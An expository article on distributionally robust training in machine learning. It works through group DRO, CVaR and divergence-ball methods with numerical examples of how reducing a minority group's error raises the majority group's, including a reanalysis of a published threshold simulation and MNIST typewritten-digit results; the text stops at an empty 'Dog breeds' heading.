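# Distributionally robust training and the trade-off between minority-group and majority-group error

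## Average error, worst-group error and robust training

Most statistical and machine-learning models are fitted by minimizing their average error over a set of examples. Distributionally robust training is a family of methods that instead minimize the error on whichever of several populations has the highest error. In practice, this shifts attention to the people for whom an ordinary model is least accurate, often a small group, and usually raises the error somewhat for the larger group.

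### Why an average hides a small group

If a population is 95 per cent one group and 5 per cent another, and a model gets 4 per cent of majority cases and 40 per cent of minority cases wrong, its average error is 0.95 × 4 + 0.05 × 40 = 5.8 per cent. Halving the minority's error to 20 per cent lowers the average by only one percentage point. A developer could achieve the same reduction by lowering the majority's error by about 1.05 points. One point of majority error affects the average as much as 19 points of minority error, so a change that lowers the majority's error by one point and raises the minority's by 18 still lowers the average.

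Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, used the term "representation disparity" for low overall loss combined with high loss in a minority group. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProME*, describe a common cause, which is that a classifier learns a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in common groups but not in rare ones.

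A minority group's small share of the data does no harm by itself. Average error and minority-group error conflict when a single model has to compromise between the groups, but if one model can be right about both, it minimises both errors. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, give the standard example of a linear regression in which the true relation is linear and the noise is symmetric with a single peak. The same coefficients then minimise the average loss and every robust version of it.

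### The min-max objective

Let θ stand for the adjustable numbers in a model and ℓ(θ; z) for its loss on an example z, a number that grows with the size of the mistake. Average-loss training, also called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), picks the θ with the lowest mean loss over all the training examples. If the examples fall into groups, the worst-group loss is the highest mean loss of any group, and the worst-group error is the highest share of wrong answers in any group.

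Distributionally robust training (DRO, for distributionally robust optimisation) replaces the one training population with a set of populations, the uncertainty set 𝒬, and solves

minimise over θ: the maximum over Q in 𝒬 of E_Q[ℓ(θ; z)]

where E_Q is the mean under population Q. The formula reads from the inside out. For a given model, find the population in the set on which its mean loss is highest; then choose the model for which that highest figure is lowest. If 𝒬 holds only the training population, this is ERM again. The populations in 𝒬 are often reweightings of the training data: the examples stay as they are and some count for more. (Sets built on Wasserstein distance, which also admit examples absent from the data, are an important exception.)

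The simplest case with a real conflict is a model that outputs the same number for everybody. Suppose the right number is 0 for the 95 per cent majority and 10 for the 5 per cent minority, and the loss is the squared error. ERM gives 0.5, the overall mean. Each member of the majority then has a loss of 0.25 and each member of the minority 90.25, for an average of 4.75. If 𝒬 contains each group as a separate population, the min-max answer is 5, and everyone's loss is 25, more than five times the average under ERM.

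The idea is much older than its use for minority groups. In their survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) trace it to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a newsvendor who must order stock knowing only the mean and variance of demand. They call 𝒬 the ambiguity set. Early work mostly used ambiguity sets like Scarf's, which include every distribution with the specified mean and variance, however implausible. In 2013 Aharon Ben-Tal and colleagues proposed sets containing every distribution within an adjustable distance of the observed data, and machine-learning researchers adopted these a few years later.

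What separates one robust method from another is mainly how it fills 𝒬, which amounts to saying who gets protection.

### Labelled groups

Group DRO needs a group label on every training example. Its uncertainty set holds every mixture of the groups, in any proportions. That sounds unmanageable, but Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, point out that it collapses. The mean loss of a mixture is a weighted average of the groups' losses, and a weighted average cannot exceed its largest member, so there is always a single group as bad as the worst mixture. The objective becomes

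minimise over θ: the maximum over groups g of the mean loss in g

and the groups' shares have dropped out of it. A group of 50 examples weighs as much as a group of 5,000.

The groups need not be demographic. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) groups a language model's training prompts by difficulty. In *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) use mathematics, code and instruction following as groups, which compete for one training budget. They also found a problem with focusing on the subject with the highest loss. Each loss is estimated from a few samples, so the highest estimate may just be the noisiest. In their plain group DRO run, the worst subject changed 52 times in 145 training steps. A brief spike in the loss on code raised that subject's weight from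 0.30 to 0.56, and the weight stayed there after code was no longer the worst subject. Their remedy keeps the robust objective but changes the weights substantially only when differences between subjects exceed the noise.

The other weakness is the list of groups. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, prove that any division of a population contains at least one group such that, if it is left off the list, either the ERM model is already optimal for the listed groups or some model that is optimal for them does worse than ERM on the omitted group. The theorem does not show that every omitted group suffers, but the concern is practical. They note that during the COVID-19 pandemic, the patient groups that mattered clinically kept changing with new variants and vaccination.

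### Any subpopulation above a given size

A developer without group labels can specify a minimum group size instead. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α is the mean loss of the worst-off fraction α of the population. In Duchi and Namkoong's account, the corresponding uncertainty set contains every population that could make up at least a fraction α of the whole. For N examples, Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, express this by limiting each example to at most 1/(αN) of the total weight.

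Suppose ten people have losses of 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 8 and 12 under some model, with a mean of 3.6. At α = 0.2, the cap on each person's weight is one half, so the worst permitted population puts half its weight on the person with loss 12 and half on the person with loss 8, which gives a CVaR of 10.

One can get the same figure without sorting anybody, from a formula that Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, worked out for investment portfolios:

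CVaR at level α = minimum over η of { η + E[(loss − η)₊] / α }

Here η is a cut-off, and (loss − η)₊ is the amount by which a loss exceeds it, or zero if it does not. With ten people and α = 0.2, the second term is half the sum of the excesses. At η = 3, the excesses are 1, 5 and 9, so the total of the two terms is 3 + 7.5 = 10.5. At η = 4, the excesses are 4 and 8, and the total is 4 + 6 = 10. The total is also 10 at η = 8, where it is 8 + 2, but rises to 11 at η = 10. Raising the cut-off by one adds one to the first term and subtracts half a point from the second for each person still above it. These changes balance when exactly two people are above the cut-off, so any cut-off from 4 to 8 gives the minimum.

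The formula lets a computer minimise over θ and η together, and the joint problem is convex if the loss is convex in θ. The CVaR also bounds the mean loss of any group with a share of at least α. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) derives this bound in one line. Among the ten people, no pair has a mean loss above 10.

The guarantee requires a lot of data. *The Privacy Price of Tail-Risk Learning* (2026) explains that only about αn of n records carry information about the tail, or 50 out of 1,000 at α = 0.05. In the worst case, estimating CVaR at that level to a given precision takes on the order of twenty times as many records as estimating a mean.

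Going back to the model that outputs one number, α works as a dial between the two groups:

| Level α | Number chosen | Loss of each majority member | Loss of each minority member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (same as ERM) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 90.25 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 81 |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 6.25 | 56.25 |
| 0.1 or less | 5 | 25 | 25 |

Duchi and Namkoong prove the general version for estimating a mean from a mixture of groups. As α shrinks, the CVaR solution moves from the overall mean to the point that is best for the worst-off group, even though the method doesn't use group labels. At first, the majority's loss rises little compared with the drop in the minority's loss. Lowering α from 1 to 0.5 reduces the minority's loss by 9.25 and raises the majority's by 0.75, while lowering it from 0.2 to 0.1 reduces the minority's loss by 31.25 and raises the majority's by 18.75.

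### Populations within a given distance

Duchi and Namkoong's main proposal sets a distance in place of a size. Let L be the weight of an example in some population Q divided by its weight in the training population. The Cressie–Read family of divergences, indexed by a number k, measures the distance of Q as the mean of

f(L) = (L^k − kL + k − 1) / (k(k − 1))

which for k = 2 is simply ½(L − 1)². The uncertainty set is a ball: every Q whose distance is at most the robustness radius ρ. For k above 1 the worst-case loss over the ball is

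minimum over η of { η + c · (E[((loss − η)₊)^m])^(1/m) }, with m = k/(k − 1) and c = (1 + k(k − 1)ρ)^(1/k)

This has the same form as the CVaR formula, except that the excess over the cut-off η is raised to a power m. Losses below η contribute nothing to the sum, and larger excesses count more than proportionally. At k = 2, m is 2; at k = 1.5, it is 3; and as k goes to infinity, m falls to 1 and the formula becomes CVaR. A lower k therefore puts more weight on the very largest losses, and it also makes the ball bigger at a given ρ. A larger ρ raises the multiplier c, which raises the cut-off and leaves fewer people in the sum.

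For the same ten people, these are the shares of the total weight that each person has in the worst permitted population:

| Person's loss | ERM | Ball, k = 2, ρ = 0.1 | CVaR, α = 0.2 | Ball, k = 2, ρ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 5.4% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 (two people) | 10% each | 6.7% each | 0 | 0 |
| 2 (two people) | 10% each | 8.0% each | 0 | 0 |
| 3 (two people) | 10% each | 9.2% each | 0 | 0 |
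| 4 | 10% | 10.5% | 0 | 4.5% |
| 8 | 10% | 15.6% | 50% | 33.3% |
| 12 | 10% | 20.7% | 50% | 62.2% |
| Weighted mean loss | 3.6 | 5.2 | 10 | 10.3 |

At ρ = 0.1 the cut-off is below zero, so all ten still get some weight, though not equal weight. At ρ = 2 the cut-off is about 3.4, and seven of the ten get no weight.

The table pairs α = 0.2 with a radius of 2 because that is the smallest radius at which the ball includes a population made up only of a group with share α. Such a population gives the group's members 1/α times their original weight and everyone else none. At k = 2, its distance from the original population is ½(1/α − 1), which is 2 for a 20 per cent group and 9.5 for a 5 per cent group. Radii from different papers are not directly comparable, because some authors omit the factor of one half. Hashimoto and colleagues omit it and also set the radius at (1/α − 1)², which is 361 for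 a 5 per cent group, although 19 would be enough to include it.

Duchi and Namkoong call the choice of k and ρ an open problem and offer heuristics for it. Sagawa and colleagues object that a ball includes populations that would never occur in practice, and that guarding against them makes a model needlessly pessimistic.

### Bad luck or bad service

Labelled groups are defined before training begins. Loss-based DRO instead applies CVaR or divergence balls to individual losses, as above, so the worst-off are whoever has the highest losses. These people may have nothing in common except bad luck. The alternative is to define groups by covariates, the model's input variables, and average out the luck within each group before identifying the worst-off.

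Suppose the ten people are of five ages, two of each, with losses of 0 and 12, 1 and 8, 3 and 4, 1 and 3, and 2 and 2. The mean losses by age are 6, 4.5, 3.5, 2 and 2. The worst-off fifth by age has a mean loss of 6, while the worst-off fifth by individual loss, the two people with losses of 12 and 8, has a mean loss of 10. The person with a loss of 12 is the same age as someone whose loss is 0.

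Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, show that the loss-based figure is never below the covariate-based one and that the two are equal when the covariates completely determine the outcome. They built a method, marginal DRO, to target the covariate-based figure. The covariates can be continuous. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, estimate a trained model's loss on the worst subpopulation of a given size, defined by attributes the user picks. A group such as everyone above a certain age is therefore covariate-defined, and nobody has to label it in advance.

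The loss-based version still has the advantage of covering every covariate-defined group of sufficient size, including ones no one thought of. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) deliberately adopts it because a large enough mass of high losses then counts whether it is spread over many kinds of case or concentrated in one. That property is right for someone worried about total harm, but for someone worried about a neglected group, it means that training can focus on cases with noisy outcomes instead of protecting that group.

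### What the minority gains and the majority pays

If ERM has found the lowest average loss, no other setting of the same model can lower the loss of one of two groups without raising the other's, because the average would then be lower still. With shares of 95 and 5 per cent, the majority's loss must rise by at least a nineteenth of any fall in the minority's loss, and it can rise by much more. In the example with one number for everybody, moving that number from 0.5 to 5 cut the minority's loss by 65.25. The minimum rise in the majority's loss was therefore about 3.4, but the loss rose by 24.75.

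The floor holds when training finds an exact minimum and loss is measured on the population that supplied the training data. Neural networks tested on fresh examples meet neither condition, so a robust model may be better for both groups, or worse for both. The effect has to be measured, and the results need to show how the minority was defined (a labelled group, everyone beyond a threshold, or whoever had the highest losses), how far its loss or error fell compared with ERM on the same model, and how far the majority's rose. Published results often give the overall average instead of the majority's figure. This understates the increase in the majority's loss or error, because the average includes the minority's improvement. In the one-number example, the average loss rose by 20.25 and the majority's by 24.75.

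## A minority defined by a threshold on one covariate

A minority can consist of everyone whose income or blood pressure is above some level, if the outcome depends on that covariate differently above that level. Duchi and Namkoong simulated such a minority in a set-up simple enough that a short calculation gives both groups' losses under any method.

### The simulation

Each simulated person has five covariates, X1 to X5, which are independent and follow the standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The outcome is

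Y = X·θ* + ε if X1 ≤ 1.645

Y = X·θ* + X1 + ε if X1 > 1.645

where X·θ* is a weighted sum of the five covariates, with weights chosen at random, and ε is a little noise with a variance of 0.01. The value 1.645 is the 95th percentile of X1, so the extra X1 applies only to the top 5 per cent. Among them, a one-unit rise in X1 adds one more unit to the outcome than it does for everybody else.

The model is linear, with one coefficient per covariate and no intercept, so it cannot fit both rules at once. Its loss is half the squared error. Duchi and Namkoong trained it on 2,000 examples, about 100 of them from the minority, first with ERM and then with divergence balls, using k = 1.5, 2 and 4 and radii ρ of 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 and 4.5. They expected ERM to do badly on the top 5 per cent and the most robust models to approach θ* with one half added to its first coefficient. They report that tail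 losses fell as ρ grew, while average performance got slightly worse.

Even at the largest of these radii, ρ = 4.5, the ball contains no population made up entirely of the minority, the top 5 per cent. It contains a population made up of a single group only if that group's share is at least 26 per cent for k = 4, 10 per cent for k = 2 or 5.2 per cent for k = 1.5. However, all the balls contain populations in which the top 5 per cent are more common than in the training data.

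### One coefficient, two losses

Leave out the noise. The other four covariates behave the same way in both groups, so every method sets their coefficients to the true values. The only thing left to choose is b, the amount added to the true coefficient on X1. The majority needs b = 0 and the minority needs b = 1. For any b in between, the model's error is bX1 for a member of the majority and (1 − b)X1 for a member of the minority, so the mean losses are

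majority: ½ · b² · A

minority: ½ · (1 − b)² · B

where A and B are the mean of X1² in each group. For a normal covariate, the mean of X1² above a cut-off c is 1 + cφ(c)/p, where φ is the normal density and p the share of people above c. At c = 1.645 this gives B = 1 + 1.645 × 0.103/0.05 = 4.39. The mean over the whole population is 1, which leaves A = 0.82 for the majority.

ERM minimises the average, and the answer works out as b = pB = 0.22. That is the minority's share of the total of X1² across the population. Because its members have large values of X1, the minority pulls on the coefficient more than four times as hard as its 5 per cent share of people would suggest. It still loses heavily:

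| b | Method that chooses it | Majority's loss | Minority's loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | ERM | 0.020 | 1.34 | 0.086 |
| 0.50 | Loss-based DRO, at its most robust | 0.103 | 0.549 | 0.125 |
| 0.70 | Group DRO, with the top 5 per cent labelled | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 0.84 | Average loss, with each group given half the total weight | 0.292 | 0.055 | 0.280 |

Under ERM the minority's loss is 1.34, which is 67 times the majority's loss of 0.020. At b = 0.5 the minority's loss is 59 per cent lower than under ERM, and the majority's is about five times as large. At b = 0.70 the minority's loss is 85 per cent lower than under ERM and the majority's is ten times as large, but the majority's loss of about 0.20 is still small compared with the minority's ERM loss.

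Duchi and Namkoong say that the solution with one half added minimises the worst expected loss across the two cases. If the expected losses are the two groups' mean losses, this is incorrect, because the minority's mean is still more than five times the majority's at b = 0.5, and the two means are equal at b = 0.70.

### The published graph

The paper describes the graph of the simulation's results in two incompatible ways. According to the text, the lines show the mean and the 90th percentile of the loss. According to the caption, they show the minority's loss and the majority's, with the minority defined as people with X1 at most 1.645, who make up 95 per cent of the population. Both descriptions remain in the version that Duchi and Namkoong published in the *Annals of Statistics* in 2021.

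If the 90th percentile in the text were taken over the whole population, it would get worse with robustness, rising from 0.065 at b = 0.22 to 0.338 at b = 0.5. Under ERM every member of the minority has a loss above 0.82, so the minority fills the top 5 per cent of losses. The 90th percentile therefore belongs to a majority member with X1 near −1.645, whose loss grows with b, and the noise is too small to reverse this. Higher percentiles do improve. The 97.5th falls from 1.17 to 0.63, close to the halving that Duchi and Namkoong predicted. It is therefore more likely that the improving line in their graph shows the minority's loss and that the inequality in the caption is reversed.

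The same calculation gives the losses at each of their radii. For k = 2 and an unlimited supply of noise-free data, they are:

| Radius ρ | b | Majority's loss | Minority's loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ERM) | 0.22 | 0.020 | 1.34 | 0.086 |
| 0.001 | 0.25 | 0.026 | 1.22 | 0.086 |
| 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.040 | 1.04 | 0.090 |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.066 | 0.79 | 0.102 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.080 | 0.68 | 0.110 |
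| 4.5 | 0.49 | 0.099 | 0.57 | 0.122 |

At a radius of only ρ = 0.1, the minority already gets about 70 per cent of the improvement that loss-based training can give it, even though a ball of that size contains a single-group population only if the group makes up at least 83 per cent of the whole. This happens because the minority's losses under ERM are so much larger than anyone else's that a modest extra weight on high losses goes mostly to the minority. Between ρ = 0 and ρ = 0.1, the majority's loss more than triples, but the average loss rises by only 19 per cent, which fits the paper's "slight degradation".

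A developer who does not know that the minority exists cannot use a table like this one to choose ρ. One of Duchi and Namkoong's heuristics sorts the training examples by outcome into five equal groups, holds out a fifth of each, and chooses the k and ρ with the lowest loss on the worst of the five held-out sets. In their second simulation, where a random 10 per cent of people follow a different slope, this heuristic lowered the minority's loss and raised the average loss very little.

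*Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (2026) finds the same pattern in models of survival time. Its simulation uses ten covariates and a 90/10 split between two groups in training. Compared with the Cox model, the standard regression for survival times, the robust methods ranked patients in the worst-off group more accurately by risk and predicted their survival probabilities better. Ranking and prediction both got worse overall, and the decline was larger for the majority.

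### The exchange rate between the groups

How much the majority pays for each unit taken off the minority's loss depends on where the model starts. Let p be the minority's share, and write ∇L for the list of slopes of a group's mean loss with respect to the model's coefficients. ERM stops where the average loss is flat, which means that

p · ∇L(minority) + (1 − p) · ∇L(majority) = 0

The two groups' slopes therefore point in opposite directions, and the majority's is p/(1 − p) times as steep. A small step that lowers the minority's mean loss raises the majority's by p/(1 − p) times as much. For a 5 per cent minority, that ratio is 1/19, the minimum given earlier. The result holds for any smooth model with any number of coefficients.

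As training gives the minority more weight, each further reduction in its loss adds more to the majority's loss. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, study two groups that follow different linear rules and have to share one linear model. They plot each possible model as a point whose coordinates are the two groups' mean losses. The best models lie on a curve, the frontier, along which one group's loss cannot fall unless the other's rises. Minimising a weighted sum of the two losses picks the point where a line with a slope set by the weights touches the curve. If the minority's weight is w and the majority's is 1 − w, a small reduction in the minority's loss at that point raises the majority's loss by w/(1 − w) times as much. ERM is the case in which w equals the minority's share of the population.

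In the threshold simulation, the rate at any b is bA/((1 − b)B), or 0.187 × b/(1 − b). It starts at 0.053, reaches 0.19 at b = 0.5, and is 0.43 at b = 0.70, which corresponds to a weight w of 0.30. A developer who asks for the lowest worst-group loss has in effect raised the minority's weight from 5 to 30 per cent, so each minority member counts about eight times as much as a majority member. There are 19 majority members for every minority member, so the last unit removed from one minority member's loss adds about eight units to the majority's total loss.

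Fallah and colleagues note that developers often weight groups by the inverse of their size, so that each contributes half of the objective. In the simulation, this shortcut goes further still and gives b = 0.84, where the exchange rate is one for one. The minority's loss is then 0.055 and the majority's 0.292, so the majority is now worse off. Fallah and colleagues warn that putting more weight on a group narrows the gap only until the losses are equal, and can widen it afterwards. Group DRO avoids this problem because it stops at that point.

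They mainly study what happens when data are limited, where the steepness of the minority's loss becomes a problem. They show that estimation error can raise one group's loss and lower the other's while barely changing the overall loss. With 2,000 examples, the ERM value of b in the threshold simulation would have a standard deviation of about 0.02 across samples. An error of that size adds only 0.0002 to the average loss, but it moves the minority's loss by about 0.07, which is more than three times the majority's entire loss, and moves the majority's loss by 0.004 in the opposite direction.

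### Why loss-based training stops at one half

CVaR with α set to 0.05, the minority's exact share, does not protect the minority as well as group DRO does. The CVaR solution is b = 0.5 for every α up to 0.10.

At b = 0.5 everyone's error is half of X1, whichever rule they follow, so their loss is X1²/8. The worst-off tenth of the population therefore consists of the people whose X1 is more than 1.645 from zero. Half of them are the minority, and the other half are majority members with X1 below −1.645, for whom the model subtracts too much. A small increase in b reduces the first half's loss by exactly as much as it raises the second half's, so the mean loss of the worst-off tenth is at its minimum. For a smaller α, b is still 0.5, because the worst-off fraction is still split evenly between the two groups, at more extreme values of X1. For a larger α the worst-off fraction includes more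 of the majority, and b falls to 0.34 at α = 0.2 and 0.24 at α = 0.5.

The same paper proves that, as α shrinks, the CVaR solution for a mixture of linear regressions approaches the one that is best for the worst-off group. That theorem doesn't apply here because it assumes that each group's covariates follow a normal distribution centred on zero. The assumption holds in Duchi and Namkoong's second simulation, where a random tenth of the people have a slope of 0.1 on one covariate and the rest have a slope of 1. As α shrinks, the robust slope approaches 0.55, midway between the two, where the groups' mean losses are equal. When α is tiny, only the very largest errors count, and training balances the factors that multiply extreme covariates in the two groups' errors. With a random minority, equal factors imply equal mean losses, because both groups have the same spread of covariates. A threshold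 minority consists entirely of people with large X1, so equal factors leave it with a mean loss more than five times the majority's.

Marginal DRO, the covariate-based method of Duchi and colleagues, does not by itself change the answer, because without noise the covariates fully determine the outcome and the method's objective equals the loss-based one. People at the two extremes of X1 form a covariate-defined group, though not the group above the threshold. But the developer can restrict which covariates may define a group. If the only one allowed is a yes-or-no variable for whether X1 exceeds 1.645, the two extremes can no longer count as a single group, and the method gives b = 0.70 for any α up to about 0.165. The developer then has to know the threshold, which is close to having labels.

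Whether b = 0.70 is better than b = 0.5 depends on how much one cares about the people with very negative X1. Their mean loss is 0.106 under ERM, 0.549 at b = 0.5 (the same as the minority's), and 1.07 at b = 0.70. Group DRO equalises the two groups' losses at 0.200, but within the majority it raises the loss of another 5 per cent of the population almost to the minority's level under ERM. Loss-based DRO protects these people without anyone having to specify them as a group, but the minority's loss is then 0.549 instead of 0.200.

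### The model as the source of the conflict

The two groups' errors trade off only because the model has one coefficient for X1, while the outcome's slope on X1 differs between the groups. A sixth input, equal to X1 when X1 exceeds 1.645 and to zero otherwise, lets the model add 1 to the slope above the threshold without changing it below. Both groups' losses then fall to zero, or to 0.005 each with the simulation's noise, and the same model is best under ERM and every form of DRO. About 100 minority examples would be enough here, because the noise is so small that the standard error of the extra slope is only 0.005.

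Several results trace the problem to misspecification, which means that no setting of the model's coefficients matches the true relation. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (2022) covers the case where the model is correctly specified. If the true relation is linear, ordinary least squares on the training population recovers coefficients that are accurate at each point, so the fitted model also works for any other population, including one made up only of the top 5 per cent. The guarantee weakens if some combination of the covariates hardly varies in the training data. *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* (2023) likewise treats a change in the mix of covariates as a serious problem when the model is misspecified. The classic response, which Shimodaira proposed in 2000, is to reweight the training examples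 to resemble the population of interest. If that population is the threshold group alone, reweighting gives b = 1, and the majority's loss rises to 0.41.

*Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that ordinary least squares can multiply the error from misspecification by up to the density ratio, which is how much more common a kind of example is in the new population than in the training data. The ratio is 20 for a 5 per cent group considered alone. In the threshold simulation, the minority's loss under ERM is 15.6 times the average loss, which is close to this limit. The paper also gives an algorithm, inspired by robust optimisation, that avoids the amplification. Its analysis assumes that some model in the class is within a fixed distance of the truth everywhere, but in the simulation the error of any single coefficient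 keeps growing with X1.

A developer who finds a large gap between groups can therefore try fixing the model before accepting higher majority-group error to reduce minority-group error. This requires knowing, or finding out, where the rule changes. Change-plane regression estimates that boundary together with a separate set of coefficients for the people on each side. In simulations for *Robust subgroup-classifier learning and testing in change-plane regressions* (2024), a version built to withstand extreme outcomes assigned people to the correct side more accurately as the sample grew.

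Fallah and colleagues note that the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lending decisions based on attributes such as race or sex, and that it is commonly interpreted to rule out separate models for each group as well. In hiring, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act discourages group-specific models. A model that lets the effect of income change at a threshold does not use group membership, so this interpretation would not by itself forbid it. But if the relation between income and default differs by race, a lender may be limited to one shared model and so unable to avoid the trade-off between the groups' errors.

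### Moving the cut-off

The threshold simulation puts the change at the top 5 per cent. If it happens higher or lower, both the size of the minority and the size of its members' X1 change, and the bill changes with them:

| Share above the change | Majority's loss, ERM | Minority's loss, ERM | Both groups' loss, equalised | Total loss added to the majority per unit removed from the minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
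| 10 per cent | 0.040 | 0.74 | 0.171 | 2.1 |
| 5 per cent | 0.020 | 1.34 | 0.200 | 3.0 |
| 1 per cent | 0.002 | 3.10 | 0.253 | 8.7 |

A rarer minority has a higher loss under ERM, and equalizing the two groups' losses raises the majority's loss by more. When the minority is the top 1 per cent, equalizing them raises the majority's loss about a hundredfold. The first unit of reduction in the minority's loss adds only 1/99 of a unit to the average majority member's loss, less than for a larger minority. But the gap between the groups is large, and the increase per unit rises to 0.36 by the time their losses are equal.

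An analyst may also put the cut-off in the wrong place. Suppose the rule still changes at 1.645, but the analyst counts everyone with X1 above 1.0 as the minority, which is 16 per cent of the population. Under the same ERM model, the minority's measured loss is 0.45 instead of the true 1.34, because two thirds of the supposed minority follow the majority's rule, which the model fits well. Group DRO trained with these labels settles at b = 0.55 and leaves the people above 1.645 with a loss of 0.45, more than twice what they would have with correct labels.

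Setting the cut-off too high does much less harm than setting it too low, because everyone above it still follows the minority's rule, with no majority members mixed in. If the analyst starts the minority at 2.0, its ERM loss is overstated at 1.75, and group DRO chooses b = 0.73. The people above 1.645 then have a loss of 0.16 and everyone else 0.22, close to the equal losses of 0.20 under the correct cut-off. In a finite sample, however, a higher cut-off leaves fewer minority examples. Only about 45 of the 2,000 have X1 above 2.0.

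With the cut-off at 1.0, the two groups' losses also cannot be made equal. Past b = 0.55, both losses rise. The gap between them keeps narrowing until b is about 0.76, but only because the better-off group's loss is rising faster. Fallah and colleagues call a population group-skewed when the fairest point on the frontier (the one with the smallest gap) is at one end, as it is here. *Minimax Pareto Fairness* (2020) gives a similar classification example with two groups of unequal size. The model with the lowest worst-group loss leaves a gap, and closing it harms the better-off group without helping the other, which the paper calls "unnecessary harm".

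The cut-offs used in practice are often conventions. Shilova, Malherbe and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables*, examined one that researchers use to divide faces into light and dark skin, a lightness of 60 on a scale from 0 to 100. They trained a classifier on 84,602 photographs of women to predict whether annotators had labelled the face attractive, a label known to be biased and chosen only for illustration. They write that one might wrongly conclude from the cut-off at 60 that the model did not discriminate by skin colour. Their method instead places the cut-off where the two groups' rates of positive predictions differ most, with an allowance for group size, and it raised their index of disparity from 0.045 to 0.079. By their formula, though, an index of 0.045 for two groups already implies a gap of at least 42 percentage points in those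 rates, so the conventional cut-off understated the disparity but can hardly have hidden it.

One response is to protect every cut-off at once. In an early example, *Fair Forests* (2017) trained decision trees on credit and health data with age as the protected attribute, either divided into two groups or left as a number. The tree that used numeric age was fairer at every possible age cut-off than the two-group tree was at the single cut-off it protected.

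Another option is to measure performance without cut-offs. *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing* (2022) kept age continuous and used logistic regression to test whether a medical model's performance rose or fell with age. As the paper acknowledges, this assumes that performance gets steadily worse for either older or younger patients. That assumption fails in the threshold simulation. At b = 0.5 the loss is X1²/8, which is equally high at both ends of the covariate and zero in the middle, so a test for an upward or downward trend would find none.

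## Typewritten digits, dog breeds and crime rates

Duchi and Namkoong also tested divergence balls on images of digits, photographs of dogs and crime statistics, without using group labels in training. Majority-group error rose slightly in the digit and crime tests. In the dog test, accuracy rose for the hardest breed and on average.

### Typewritten digits

MNIST is a standard set of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. Duchi and Namkoong replaced 0, 6, 10, 60, 100 or 600 images of each digit with typewritten versions in various fonts, so between zero and 10 per cent of the images were typewritten. They used LeNet, a small neural network, to turn each image into 4,509 numbers, then trained a linear classifier on those numbers with k = 2 and several radii. At ρ = 50, the largest radius in their table of results, the ball includes every group that makes up at least 1 per cent of the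 data.

Each cell below gives the percentage of typewritten test images that ERM got wrong, followed by the figure for ρ = 50:

| Typewritten share in training | None | 0.1% | 0.17% | 1% | 1.67% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All digits | 17.35 → 16.78 | 12.14 → 10.40 | 11.05 → 9.48 | 6.01 → 5.18 | 5.07 → 3.82 | 2.10 → 0.61 |
| Digit 3 | 6.69 → 6.69 | 6.89 → 6.99 | 6.89 → 7.19 | 4.92 → 3.54 | 4.63 → 3.54 | 2.66 → 0.69 |
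| Digit 6 | 35.63 → 38.39 | 21.06 → 14.27 | 19.69 → 12.80 | 7.97 → 7.97 | 6.59 → 5.91 | 1.77 → 0.39 |
| Digit 9 | 30.12 → 25.98 | 21.95 → 17.03 | 19.00 → 10.83 | 10.73 → 5.81 | 9.35 → 4.13 | 3.44 → 0.59 |

Error on typewritten digits fell by 0.6 to 1.7 points. Error on handwritten digits rose by at most 0.1 to 0.2 points and stayed below 1 per cent. This increase is small, but it applies to many more images. In 60,000 images with a 10 per cent typewritten share, the robust model makes about 89 fewer mistakes on typewritten digits and up to 54 to 108 more on handwritten ones. At a 0.17 per cent share, it makes one or two fewer typewritten mistakes and up to 60 to 120 more handwritten ones.

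Robust training reduced error about as much as adding two-thirds more typewritten images would have. With 60 of these images, its error was 10.40 per cent, compared with 11.05 per cent for ERM with 100. With 600, its error was 5.18 per cent, slightly higher than the 5.07 per cent for ERM with 1,000.

Robust training did not reduce error in every case. With no typewritten images in training, error on the digit 6 rose by 2.8 points. The ball only reweights training images, so no population in it contained a typewritten digit, and the method gave no guarantee about them. Error on the digit 3, which was already easy, rose slightly when the share of typewritten images was 0.1 and 0.17 per cent. The error rates for individual digits all correspond to whole numbers of images out of 1,016, so those two increases amount to one image and three images, compared with 28 for the digit 6.

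Levy and colleagues repeated the test in 2020 with 60,000 handwritten and 600 typewritten images. Robust training lowered the loss on the worst subgroup, usually the typewritten 9, by 17.5 to 27 per cent, but improved accuracy on it only slightly. Average accuracy did not visibly change, and average loss rose slightly. Their ERM baseline was stronger than Duchi and Namkoong's because they had tuned its regularisation for the hardest typewritten digit.

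They also give a reason to expect little change in accuracy. If every loss is either 0 or 1, the worst-case loss over a ball depends only on the share of mistakes, so the model with the fewest mistakes is also the most robust. Robust training on a smooth loss can make a model less confident in its wrong answers about typewritten digits without making it much more accurate.

### Dog breeds

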